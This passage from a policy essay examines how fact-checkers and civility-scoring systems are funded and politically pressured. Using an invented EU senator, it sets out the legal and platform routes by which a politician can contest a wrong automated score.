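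The critics argued that the First Amendment would stop the government from driving advertisers away from those sites, so the government shouldn't fund an organisation that tried to. The American funders said their grants paid for work on foreign disinformation. That distinction is fair, but a grant for one project can also help pay an organisation's rent and senior staff. The National Endowment for Democracy ended its support in February 2023, and British funding also stopped that year.

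Critics also attacked GDI's definition of disinformation, which covers harmful narratives even if the individual facts are true. In 2024 the British site UnHerd reported that GDI had justified giving it a poor rating partly by pointing to a columnist known for gender-critical views. Readers expect "disinformation" to mean false claims, so the complaint about validity would apply even if GDI had never taken public money.

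The grants aren't evidence that officials asked for any particular score, and GDI might have produced the same list without them. An auditor would need to read the messages between GDI and its funders, or compare its scores before and after the grants. But GDI lost some legitimacy whether or not the scores changed, because public funding gave its critics a reason to treat its opinions as the government's.

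The EU is about to run a similar risk. In November 2025 the European Commission announced support for a network of fact-checkers covering all the EU's official languages. Supporters can point to the funding lost since Meta and USAID withdrew, and to small countries where readers alone could never pay for fact-checking. The objection is that the Commission also enforces the Digital Services Act, and that European fact-checkers judge claims about the Commission. The Commission could partly answer this objection by letting an outside panel award the money for several years at a time, with no right to reclaim it because of a verdict.

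### When a government punishes

On 2 December 2025 the State Department told American consulates to check whether applicants for H-1B visas, which let skilled foreigners work in the United States, had worked in fields such as fact-checking, content moderation and online safety. WBHM's *State Department to deny visas to fact checkers and others, citing ‘censorship’* quotes the instruction to look for grounds to refuse anyone "responsible for, or complicit in, censorship" of speech that American law protects.

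The department said it didn't want foreigners coming to work as censors of Americans, and noted that social media companies had once locked Trump out of his accounts. A government has wide freedom to decide whom it admits. Some content moderators do remove lawful speech, but a fact-checker who publishes an article removes nothing. In a statement that VERA Files published, the International Fact-Checking Network called fact-checking journalism and said the directive wrongly confused it with censorship. The Knight Institute's *New Trump Administration Visa Vetting Policy Targeting Online Trust and Safety Workers* (2025) called the policy unconstitutional.

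Three weeks later the department barred five Europeans from the country, including GDI's chief executive, Clare Melford, and Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner. An official said that GDI had used American taxpayers' money to promote the blacklisting of American speech, and GDI called the ban an authoritarian attack on free speech. The same department had given GDI a grant four years earlier, in 2021, under a different president. A fact-checker considering public money should probably expect its funder's politics to change.

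Courts have offered some protection from political pressure. Law360's *DC Judge Stays State Dept. 'Censorship' Policy* reports that a federal judge in Washington temporarily blocked a State Department policy aimed at people who work on content moderation. The judge found that a coalition of researchers would probably show that the policy unlawfully targeted people for protected views and work.

Such pressure could affect an audit before anyone publishes a verdict. A foreign researcher who hopes to work in California now has a reason not to test how Grok treats American politicians. In the network's survey, 29.2% of organisations reported pressure, restrictions or interference from a government in 2025. Among those harassed by any source, 17.1% said they had to make changes such as altering bylines, pausing coverage or adding security. When organisations paused coverage, some claims got no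 verdict, although the survey doesn't identify which ones.

### Whom the public would accept

In a 2019 Pew Research Center survey of Americans, 70% of Republicans said fact-checkers tend to favour one side, compared with 29% of Democrats. This gap is evidence about trust in fact-checkers, and it would look much the same whether Republicans had noticed real bias or had heard their leaders allege it.

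People can distrust fact-checkers without preferring the alternatives. When the Reuters Institute asked people in 48 countries and territories in 2025 where they would check a doubtful story, 38% chose a news source they trusted, 25% a fact-checking site and 9% an AI chatbot. People could choose more than one answer.

Cameron Martel and colleagues showed 3,000 Americans descriptions of panels that would decide whether online content was harmfully misleading. People thought expert panels were more legitimate than juries of ordinary users or a computer algorithm. Republicans rated the experts lower than Democrats did, but still above a basic jury of ordinary users. People considered a jury about as legitimate as the experts if it was larger and politically balanced, knew something about the news, and discussed the content before deciding.

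This is encouraging for an auditor of speech-grading systems, because the auditor can choose the features that raised a jury's legitimacy. But people were judging descriptions of panels that had not yet ruled against anyone they supported.

### Which safeguards have held

Fact-checkers are usually advised to spread their income across many funders, but few have managed it. In the network's survey, 56.9% of organisations got at least half their revenue from one source, and only 10.9% had no source that provided more than 24%. Peter Erdelyi, a Hungarian media executive, told GlobalFact that of 20 organisations he had studied, only two or three lived on donations alone. Several funders can also withdraw at about the same time, as Meta did in the United States and USAID did around the world in 2025. Readers who pay may leave if the verdicts annoy them, so a fact-checker with a partisan audience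 has a reason to please it.

An endowment protects against this better, because nobody can withdraw the money after an unwelcome result. Meta did something similar for its Oversight Board by putting $130 million into a trust in 2019. The board has remained willing to criticise Meta. Its *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* (March 2026) warned of dangers in repressive countries, tense elections and crises. In September the board urged Meta not to treat notes as a replacement for fact-checking, according to Geo News' *Oversight Board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026).

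The trust did not give the board much influence over Meta. Engadget's *Oversight Board tells Meta expanding Community Notes outside of US* reports that Meta didn't consult the board before ending American fact-checking. In its *Community Notes PAO*, Meta agreed only in part to the board's request for regular reports on how the company chooses countries. This lack of influence matters less for an auditor, whose job is mostly to publish honest results.

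Endowments can also stop producing enough income. Nelson Poynter left his Florida newspaper to the institute that now bears his name, so that the paper's profits would pay for the institute's work. When newspaper profits collapsed, the institute had to look for grants, and its fact-checking network later took money from Meta.

Fixed terms and cross-party appointment have a mixed record. Members of the Federal Trade Commission serve seven-year terms, and no more than three of the five may belong to one party. President Trump nevertheless dismissed both Democratic members in March 2025, so neither rule was protecting the agency when it demanded NewsGuard's files two months later. The Federal Election Commission, when full, has three members from each party and needs four votes to act. This prevents either party from using it against the other, but it often deadlocks.

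Britain appoints the head of its National Audit Office more carefully. The prime minister and the opposition politician who chairs the public accounts committee must agree on a candidate. The auditor then serves a single ten-year term, and so has no reason to please anyone in the hope of reappointment. Removing the auditor requires a vote in both houses of Parliament.

Mixed panels can help even when their members are partisan. Sunstein and colleagues found that a judge sitting with two colleagues aligned with the other party tended to vote more like them. An auditor could have markers from opposing parties label speeches separately, then discuss the disputed ones together.

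Random assignment of auditors has the best experimental support, since pollution auditors in Gujarat reported more truthfully under a scheme that included it. But its effect depends on who is in the pool. In Amarillo, Texas, one federal judge heard almost every civil case for years, so plaintiffs could pick their judge by filing there. Choosing at random among three large accounting firms would also change little if all three followed the same cautious advice.

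| Safeguard | Main weakness | A design that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Many small funders | They can leave at the same time | Commitments for several years, with different end dates |
| Endowment | Its income can fall | Spread the investments and publish the accounts |
| Fixed terms | A powerful politician may dismiss people anyway | One long term, with removal only by agreement between parties |
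| Cross-party appointment | Deadlock | A chair whom both sides accept |
| Random assignment | Too few auditors, or auditors too alike | A larger pool that includes universities and civil society groups |

Platforms, newspapers and foundations could pay into a common fund. Administrators chosen by agreement between rival parties could then draw an auditor for each grader from a pool of auditors. That would make it hard for an operator or a single party to punish the auditor. A determined government could still refuse visas or demand files, so the pool should include auditors in more than one country.

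## What a wrong score does and how a politician can challenge it

Even an auditor with secure funding and good judgement will miss some mistakes, so some politicians will have wrong scores. Their rights should depend on how much harm the wrong score does. A wrongly low score that few people see should be corrected quickly, but politicians should have stronger rights if the score leads a platform to hide their posts.

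### How politicians react to being graded

In *The Effect of Fact-checking on Elites*, Nyhan and Reifler (2014) tested whether the threat of a bad grade changes what politicians say. Before the 2012 US elections, they randomly assigned 1,169 state legislators in nine states to three groups. One group got three letters about how a bad PolitiFact rating could damage their reputation and chances of re-election. Another got letters that mentioned only a study of accuracy, and the third got no letters.

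| | Warned about fact-checkers | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Got a negative PolitiFact rating | 4 (1.0%) | 14 (1.8%) |
| Had a claim questioned in the media | 1 (0.3%) | 8 (1.0%) |
| Either | 5 (1.3%) | 22 (2.8%) |

The warned legislators didn't seem to speak less, judging by their news coverage and the size of their websites. This is encouraging, but it rests on only 27 legislators, and the difference in PolitiFact ratings could easily be chance. The combined result is significant only on a one-sided test, which checks for a fall but not a rise. Nyhan and Reifler acknowledge that legislators could also have avoided trouble by making vaguer claims.

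A later experiment suggests that some politicians do this. Andrea Mattozzi, Samuel Nocito and Francesco Sobbrio worked with an Italian fact-checking organisation to test how 55 members of parliament reacted to fact-checks of their false statements. The politicians made fewer false statements for several weeks afterwards, but also seemed to make fewer checkable statements.

If grades change politicians' behaviour, wrong grades can change it for the worse. For example, a politician may stop reading out racist abuse she has received if a system marks her down for it.

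### What ratings do to voters and readers

Voters seem harder to sway. In 2016 Nyhan, Reifler and two colleagues showed Donald Trump's supporters corrections of his claims. The supporters' factual beliefs became more accurate, but their opinion of him barely changed.

News ratings also have small effects on most readers. In *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality*, Aslett, Guess and colleagues (2022) gave randomly chosen Americans an incentive to install NewsGuard's browser extension, which puts green or red shields beside links, and nearly all did. After about three weeks, the researchers found no average change in the quality of the news people read, their belief in false stories or their trust in the media.

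Most participants had little room to improve, because more than 65% had not visited a single unreliable site in the weeks before the trial. Among the 10% with the worst news diets, the average reliability score of the news they read rose by 5.4% during the trial and by 8.6% in the two weeks after the free extension stopped working. But Aslett and colleagues hadn't planned this analysis in advance, so the gain is only suggestive.

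A wrong score on a website therefore probably does modest harm by influencing the people who read it. The harm can be greater in a close local race or when reporters repeat a ranking for years. No published experiment appears to have tested whether an automated civility score changes votes.

### When a company acts on the score

A voter who sees a low score can weigh it against everything else she knows about the politician, but a platform that uses the score in its ranking software can cut the politician's audience without anyone reading the score.

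Emmanuel Vincent and colleagues studied Facebook's policy of showing less from websites and groups that repeatedly shared false information. In 2022 they reported that engagement with a website or group fell significantly after fact-checkers had rated two or more of its links false. Vincent founded Science Feedback, one of Facebook's fact-checking partners, but the result is plausible because the policy was meant to reduce engagement.

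Lost advertising is harder to measure, because an outlet rarely learns which companies decided not to advertise. Younes (2024), a lawyer for the conservative outlets the Daily Wire and The Federalist, told Congress that lists from NewsGuard and the Global Disinformation Index had "severely impacted" both. This was an allegation on behalf of her clients, not a measurement. Few politicians live on advertising income, but some earn money from their videos, and a platform can cut off that income.

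### One senator and five routes

Ana Marek is an invented senator in an EU country. A university laboratory's dashboard counts 90 personal attacks in her 5,000 statements, a rate of 1.8%, and ranks her among the least civil members. But 50 of the 90 are abusive messages that she received and read aloud in a debate about online harassment, so her true rate is 0.8%.

Her options include the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data.

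| Route | Reasons | Reply | Correction | Removal | Damages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the operator | If it agrees | If it agrees, or if national law requires it | If it agrees | If it agrees | Very unlikely |
| Platform complaint, then an outside dispute body | Yes, for restrictions on her posts | She can argue her case | May restore her reach but leaves the score | Only of posts that break the law or the platform's rules | No |
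| GDPR | Yes | In some automated decisions | Of factual errors | Sometimes | For proven harm |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Yes, in narrow cases | No | No | No | No |
| Defamation suit | Sometimes, through evidence in court | Rarely | Sometimes | Sometimes | Yes |

An American senator graded by an American laboratory would normally have only the operator's own procedure and the courts.

### Asking the operator

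The quickest way for Marek to challenge her score is to send the laboratory the 50 statements and a recording of the debate. If the laboratory agrees with her, it can recalculate her rate within days. It should also check her colleagues' scores for the same mistake.

If the laboratory disagrees, Marek may want a reply published beside her score. In France, people named in an online publication can demand one. The German right of reply covers only statements of fact, so it could apply to the claim that she made 90 personal attacks but probably not to a description of her as uncivil. A reply leaves the wrong figure in the ranking and in anything else that uses the data, but it lets readers see that she disputes the figure and why.

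### When a correction looks partisan

An operator that delays a correction may no longer be able to make one without seeming to help a candidate. GovTrack, an American website that tracks Congress, had this problem in 2024.

GovTrack ranked Kamala Harris the most liberal senator of 2019 in one of its yearly report cards. The ranking depended on which bills senators sponsored and cosponsored, so it graded her legislative record and not her speech (Wisconsin Watch, 2024). News outlets covered the ranking widely during the 2020 election, according to Fox News. GovTrack's founder, Joshua Tauberer, warned in 2020 that data from a single year were unreliable. The site stopped making single-year report cards but left the old ones online.

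On 21 July 2024 President Biden withdrew from the election and endorsed Harris. The next day, Tauberer took the single-year pages down. Elon Musk shared a Grok summary headed "GovTrack Removes Kamala Harris' Liberal Ranking" and added that people were trying to "erase the Internet". In *GovTrack Deletes Website Ranking Harris as 2019’s ‘Most Liberal Senator’*, Straight Arrow News calculated that 92% of the coverage of the removal came from right-leaning media and 7% from left-leaning media.

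Payne (2024), in *GovTrack Did NOT Delete Only Kamala Harris' 2019 Voting Report Card*, reported that Tauberer had removed the single-year pages for every legislator. A two-year report card was still online, and it ranked Harris second most liberal, behind Bernie Sanders. This is good evidence against the charge that he wanted to protect her, since that ranking was almost as awkward for her campaign.

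Tauberer told Payne that he acted when he did because he saw attention going to pages he had warned about. That is understandable, but people will always pay most attention to a politician's score when it matters most to her campaign. Removing the pages in 2020 would have attracted little notice. In 2024, he could have left them up and informed readers with a prominent warning.

Marek's laboratory should therefore correct her score as soon as it confirms the mistake, even during a campaign. It should keep the old score visible beside the new one, date and explain the change, and list every other politician whose score changed for the same reason.

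### Complaining to a platform

If a very large social media platform shows Marek's posts to fewer people because of the laboratory's score, the Digital Services Act gives her rights against the platform that she doesn't have against the laboratory. The platform must tell her why it restricted her posts. Under Article 20, she has at least six months to complain to the platform for free, and the platform can't leave the decision entirely to software. Article 21 lets her take the dispute to an independent body, free or for a small fee.

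People who complain to platforms often win. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that platforms reversed about 30% of the 165 million decisions that users contested. Maynard, a blogger who analysed the platforms' reports for late 2025, found that platforms fully or partly reversed their decisions in 39.1% of the complaints for which they disclosed outcomes. Google Search disclosed no outcomes for the 17.8 million complaints it recorded. Neither percentage is an error rate for all decisions, because people mostly contest the ones they think are wrong.

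Outside bodies handle far fewer disputes. Appeals Centre Europe received more than 24,000 disputes and made about 10,300 decisions in the year to March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026).

| Decision | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Overturned the platform after seeing the content | 1,714 | 17% |
| Upheld the platform after seeing the content | 1,193 | 12% |
| Ruled for the user by default, because the platform didn't supply the content | 7,378 | 72% |

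The centre disagreed with the platform in 59% of the cases it could examine. But it decided most cases by default, mainly disputes about suspended accounts, and a default ruling doesn't establish whether the platform was right. The rulings don't bind platforms, although platforms must engage with the process in good faith.

Whether a win changes anything depends heavily on the platform. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports results from User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin. TikTok ended up handling the content as User Rights recommended in nearly 90% of cases, compared with about 13% for Meta's platforms. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, so they have an interest in how its work looks, but that interest is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

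The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reports a better figure for Meta, which carried out about half of the Appeals Centre's decisions, but that figure counts only cases in which Meta responded.

Marek would have trouble even with a cooperative platform. The Appeals Centre began taking disputes about demoted content only in March 2026. Its decisions took 65 days on average, so a six-week campaign would be over before she got one. The centre judges whether a platform followed its own policies, so if the policy is to demote anyone whose attack rate exceeds 1.5%, it might find that the platform followed the policy even if her rate was wrong.

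The platform could also deny that it had restricted anything. The duty to give reasons covers restrictions on content that a platform considers illegal or against its terms. A platform that simply ranks civil politicians higher could argue that Marek broke no rule and suffered no restriction. She would then have only the general description of the ranking system that the Act requires the platform to publish.

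A false verdict from Grok is harder still to challenge this way, because Grok's answer doesn't restrict her posts. She could report the answer to X as illegal or against its rules and contest a refusal to remove it, but few platforms have a rule against inaccurate statements about a senator. The Appeals Centre also doesn't take disputes about X.

### Using data protection law

The GDPR applies to the laboratory as well as the platform. Marek can normally ask for a copy of the labels attached to her name and have inaccurate data corrected.

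An EU case about exams suggests that a politician's right to correct a score is limited. Peter Nowak, an Irish trainee accountant, failed an exam and asked to see his script. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that his answers and the examiner's comments were his personal data. But it said he couldn't use the right of correction to change wrong answers, only to fix errors such as someone mixing up his script with another candidate's.

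Marek's complaint resembles the case of the mixed-up scripts, because the laboratory attributed other people's insults to her. If she had called a minister a crook and argued that this shouldn't count as a personal attack, her complaint would be more like a challenge to an examiner's opinion, and the right of correction probably wouldn't help.

A politician has stronger rights when software alone makes a decision that affects her legally or in a similarly significant way. Article 22 of the GDPR allows such decisions only in limited circumstances. If the decision is based on a contract or her consent, she has the right to give her view, contest the decision and have a person review it.

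The laboratory might answer that it only publishes a number and that the platform makes the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, made a similar argument about its credit scores. In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract with someone. Otherwise the agency could say it made no decision, and a bank could say it didn't know how the agency had calculated the score.

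The same reasoning could apply to a laboratory whose score largely determines how many people see Marek's posts. The court would first have to accept that losing reach affects her as seriously as losing a loan. In 2024, a district court in Amsterdam found that X had made an automated decision with significant effects when it hid the account of a Dutch researcher who used it for his work. That ruling offers Marek some support, since a politician also needs an audience for her work.

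The SCHUFA ruling would probably not help a politician against voters who read the score and decide for themselves, because their decisions aren't automated and nobody can make them explain their votes.

If Article 22 applies, Marek is also entitled to an explanation. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled in the case of an Austrian woman who had been refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract based on a credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that she was entitled to a clear explanation of how her data had produced the result, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that a company could show how different data would have changed the outcome.

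The operator might explain to Marek that the model treated 50 quoted messages as her own words, and that her rate would have been 0.8% without them. That explanation would be much more useful to her than the prompt or the model's technical documentation. If the operator claimed that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it would have to show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which would decide how much she could see.

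These rights may not apply if the operator counts as a journalist. Article 85 of the GDPR requires EU countries to make exemptions for journalistic and academic work where they are needed to protect free expression, and these exemptions differ by country. In 2008 the Court of Justice defined journalism broadly, as disclosing information, opinions or ideas to the public. The case concerned a Finnish company that had published the tax details of 1.2 million people. The Finnish courts later decided that publishing so much raw data was not journalism and banned it, and the European Court of Human Rights accepted the ban in 2017.

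A dashboard that publishes millions of machine-made labels is a little like the Finnish database, but it covers what politicians say in public, which is much closer to ordinary journalism than a private person's income is. Many operators would therefore have a good claim to the exemption. That is mostly desirable, because a minister shouldn't be able to use privacy law to inspect a reporter's notes about her.

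### The right to an explanation under the AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act lets people ask for an explanation when an organisation uses a high-risk system to make a decision about them. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

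The right to an explanation under Article 86 of the EU AI Act would add little for Marek. It covers only high-risk systems, which many civility rankings probably aren't, and the rules for those systems don't apply yet. Publishing a score also may not count as a decision about her. If a platform did make such a decision, the GDPR might already entitle her to an explanation, in which case Article 86 wouldn't apply. Even a successful request wouldn't get the score corrected.

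### Suing the rater

Courts can award damages, but a politician or news outlet that sues over a rating will usually lose if the judge considers the rating an opinion. Consortium News's suit against NewsGuard is an example.

Lauria (2025), the editor of Consortium News, gives the site's account of its dispute with NewsGuard in *Consortium News' Suit Against NewsGuard & the USG*. NewsGuard first contacted the site in March 2022 to ask about its "publication of false content", and apologised for the wording when the site objected that it sounded like a verdict. Consortium News then sent a 7,500-word defence of its claims that the United States had backed a coup in Ukraine in 2014 and that neo-Nazis had real influence there. A right of reply doesn't oblige a rater to change its mind, and NewsGuard still published a negative rating in August.

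NewsGuard gave the site 47.5 points out of 100, and its users saw a red flag beside every article. Lauria objects that it had examined only six articles out of about 25,000, which he says leaves a margin of error of about 40 percentage points. This is the usual calculation for a random sample of six:

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{6}} \approx 0.40$$

But NewsGuard was looking for examples of false claims, not estimating what share of the articles were false, and six articles can be enough to show that a site has published some. They can't show how common such claims are, so Lauria has a fair point about readers who took the flag as a judgement on an article that nobody at NewsGuard had read.

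The site's publisher sued NewsGuard for defamation, seeking $13.6 million in punitive damages. It also sued the government, arguing that a $749,387 Pentagon contract had made NewsGuard an arm of the state. Judge Katherine Polk Failla dismissed the whole case in 2025. Reason's *Federal Judge Tosses Defamation Lawsuit Against NewsGuard* reports that she found the ratings were opinions and that the publisher had not plausibly alleged they were false. She also found that the publisher had not shown that the government controlled NewsGuard's decisions, or that NewsGuard had acted with actual malice, meaning that it knew its statements were false or recklessly ignored the possibility. Consortium News then paid $65,000 towards NewsGuard's legal fees.

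Reason adds that another rater called the same site "mostly factual", while a third found it unreliable. This disagreement supports the view that such ratings are opinions, but an outlet can still lose readers or advertisers because of one.

Losing reach because of an opinion doesn't turn that opinion into defamation either. The television journalist John Stossel sued Meta and Science Feedback over labels that reportedly reduced the distribution of two of his videos about climate change and wildfires. A judge dismissed the case for good, according to Law Street Media's *Journalist’s Defamation Claim Against Meta Platforms and Fact-Checking Contractor Tossed for Good*.

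Outlets have had more success against a government that promoted the raters. The Daily Wire, The Federalist's publisher and the state of Texas sued the State Department over its support for rating tools. The *Consent Decree* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas bars the department from funding or promoting rating tools intended to suppress, demonetise or fact-check Americans' protected speech. The decree lasts until January 2036 and exempts crowdsourced tools such as Community Notes. It is a settlement rather than a ruling, and the department's leaders shared much of the plaintiffs' view by the time it was reached. Private raters can still publish the same scores.

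Marek's case is stronger than Consortium News's in one respect. The laboratory stated as fact that she had made 90 personal attacks, and a recording shows that 50 of them were other people's words. If she sued in the United States, she would still have to prove actual malice. That would be very hard for the first publication, but easier if the laboratory published the same figure again after seeing her recording. So even a politician who expects to sue should complain to the operator first.

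European courts also protect harsh opinions about politicians. In Lingens v. Austria (1986), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for a journalist who had accused the Austrian chancellor of "the basest opportunism". It held that nobody can be required to prove a value judgement, and that politicians must tolerate more criticism than private people. Marek might therefore get the 90 corrected, but probably not the word "uncivil".

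### When powerful people use appeals

Every route that helps Marek is also open to a politician whose bad score is correct. If her party has 60 senators and contests 90 labels for each, the laboratory that publishes the ranking has 5,400 statements to check. At five minutes each, that would take 450 hours, or about 11 weeks of full-time work for one person. A small laboratory might take the ranking down rather than check them all.

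The threat of a lawsuit can have the same effect, even if the politician would lose. Under an EU directive that member states had to adopt by May 2026, judges can quickly dismiss manifestly unfounded suits against public participation and make the claimant pay the costs. The directive covers only civil cases with a cross-border element, so it may not protect a laboratory sued by a senator from the same country unless national law goes further.

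Appeals can also make comparisons between politicians less fair, even when every correction is justified. Suppose that two senators each make 5,000 statements, and that a system correctly flags 30 attacks by each and wrongly flags 20 other statements by each. Both have a rate of 1.0%. If one senator has the staff to get her 20 wrong flags removed, her rate falls to 0.6% while her colleague's stays at 1.0%, and readers see a difference in civility that doesn't exist.

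Operators can reduce both problems. They can limit how many labels a politician may contest at once and give priority to those that affect her rank most. The Digital Services Act already lets platforms suspend people who keep filing baseless complaints. When an appeal exposes a type of mistake, the operator can search every politician's record for it before updating any scores. It can also publish each appeal with its outcome, so that voters can see which politicians contested hundreds of labels and lost.

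Removal is the remedy most open to abuse, because voters lose the evidence along with the mistake. An operator should remove a score only if it can't correct the score, for example because it has lost the underlying texts. A platform that uses the score to limit a politician's reach should suspend that use while someone checks a serious complaint. The score can stay online with a note that the politician disputes it, so a politician whose bad score is correct gains little by complaining.
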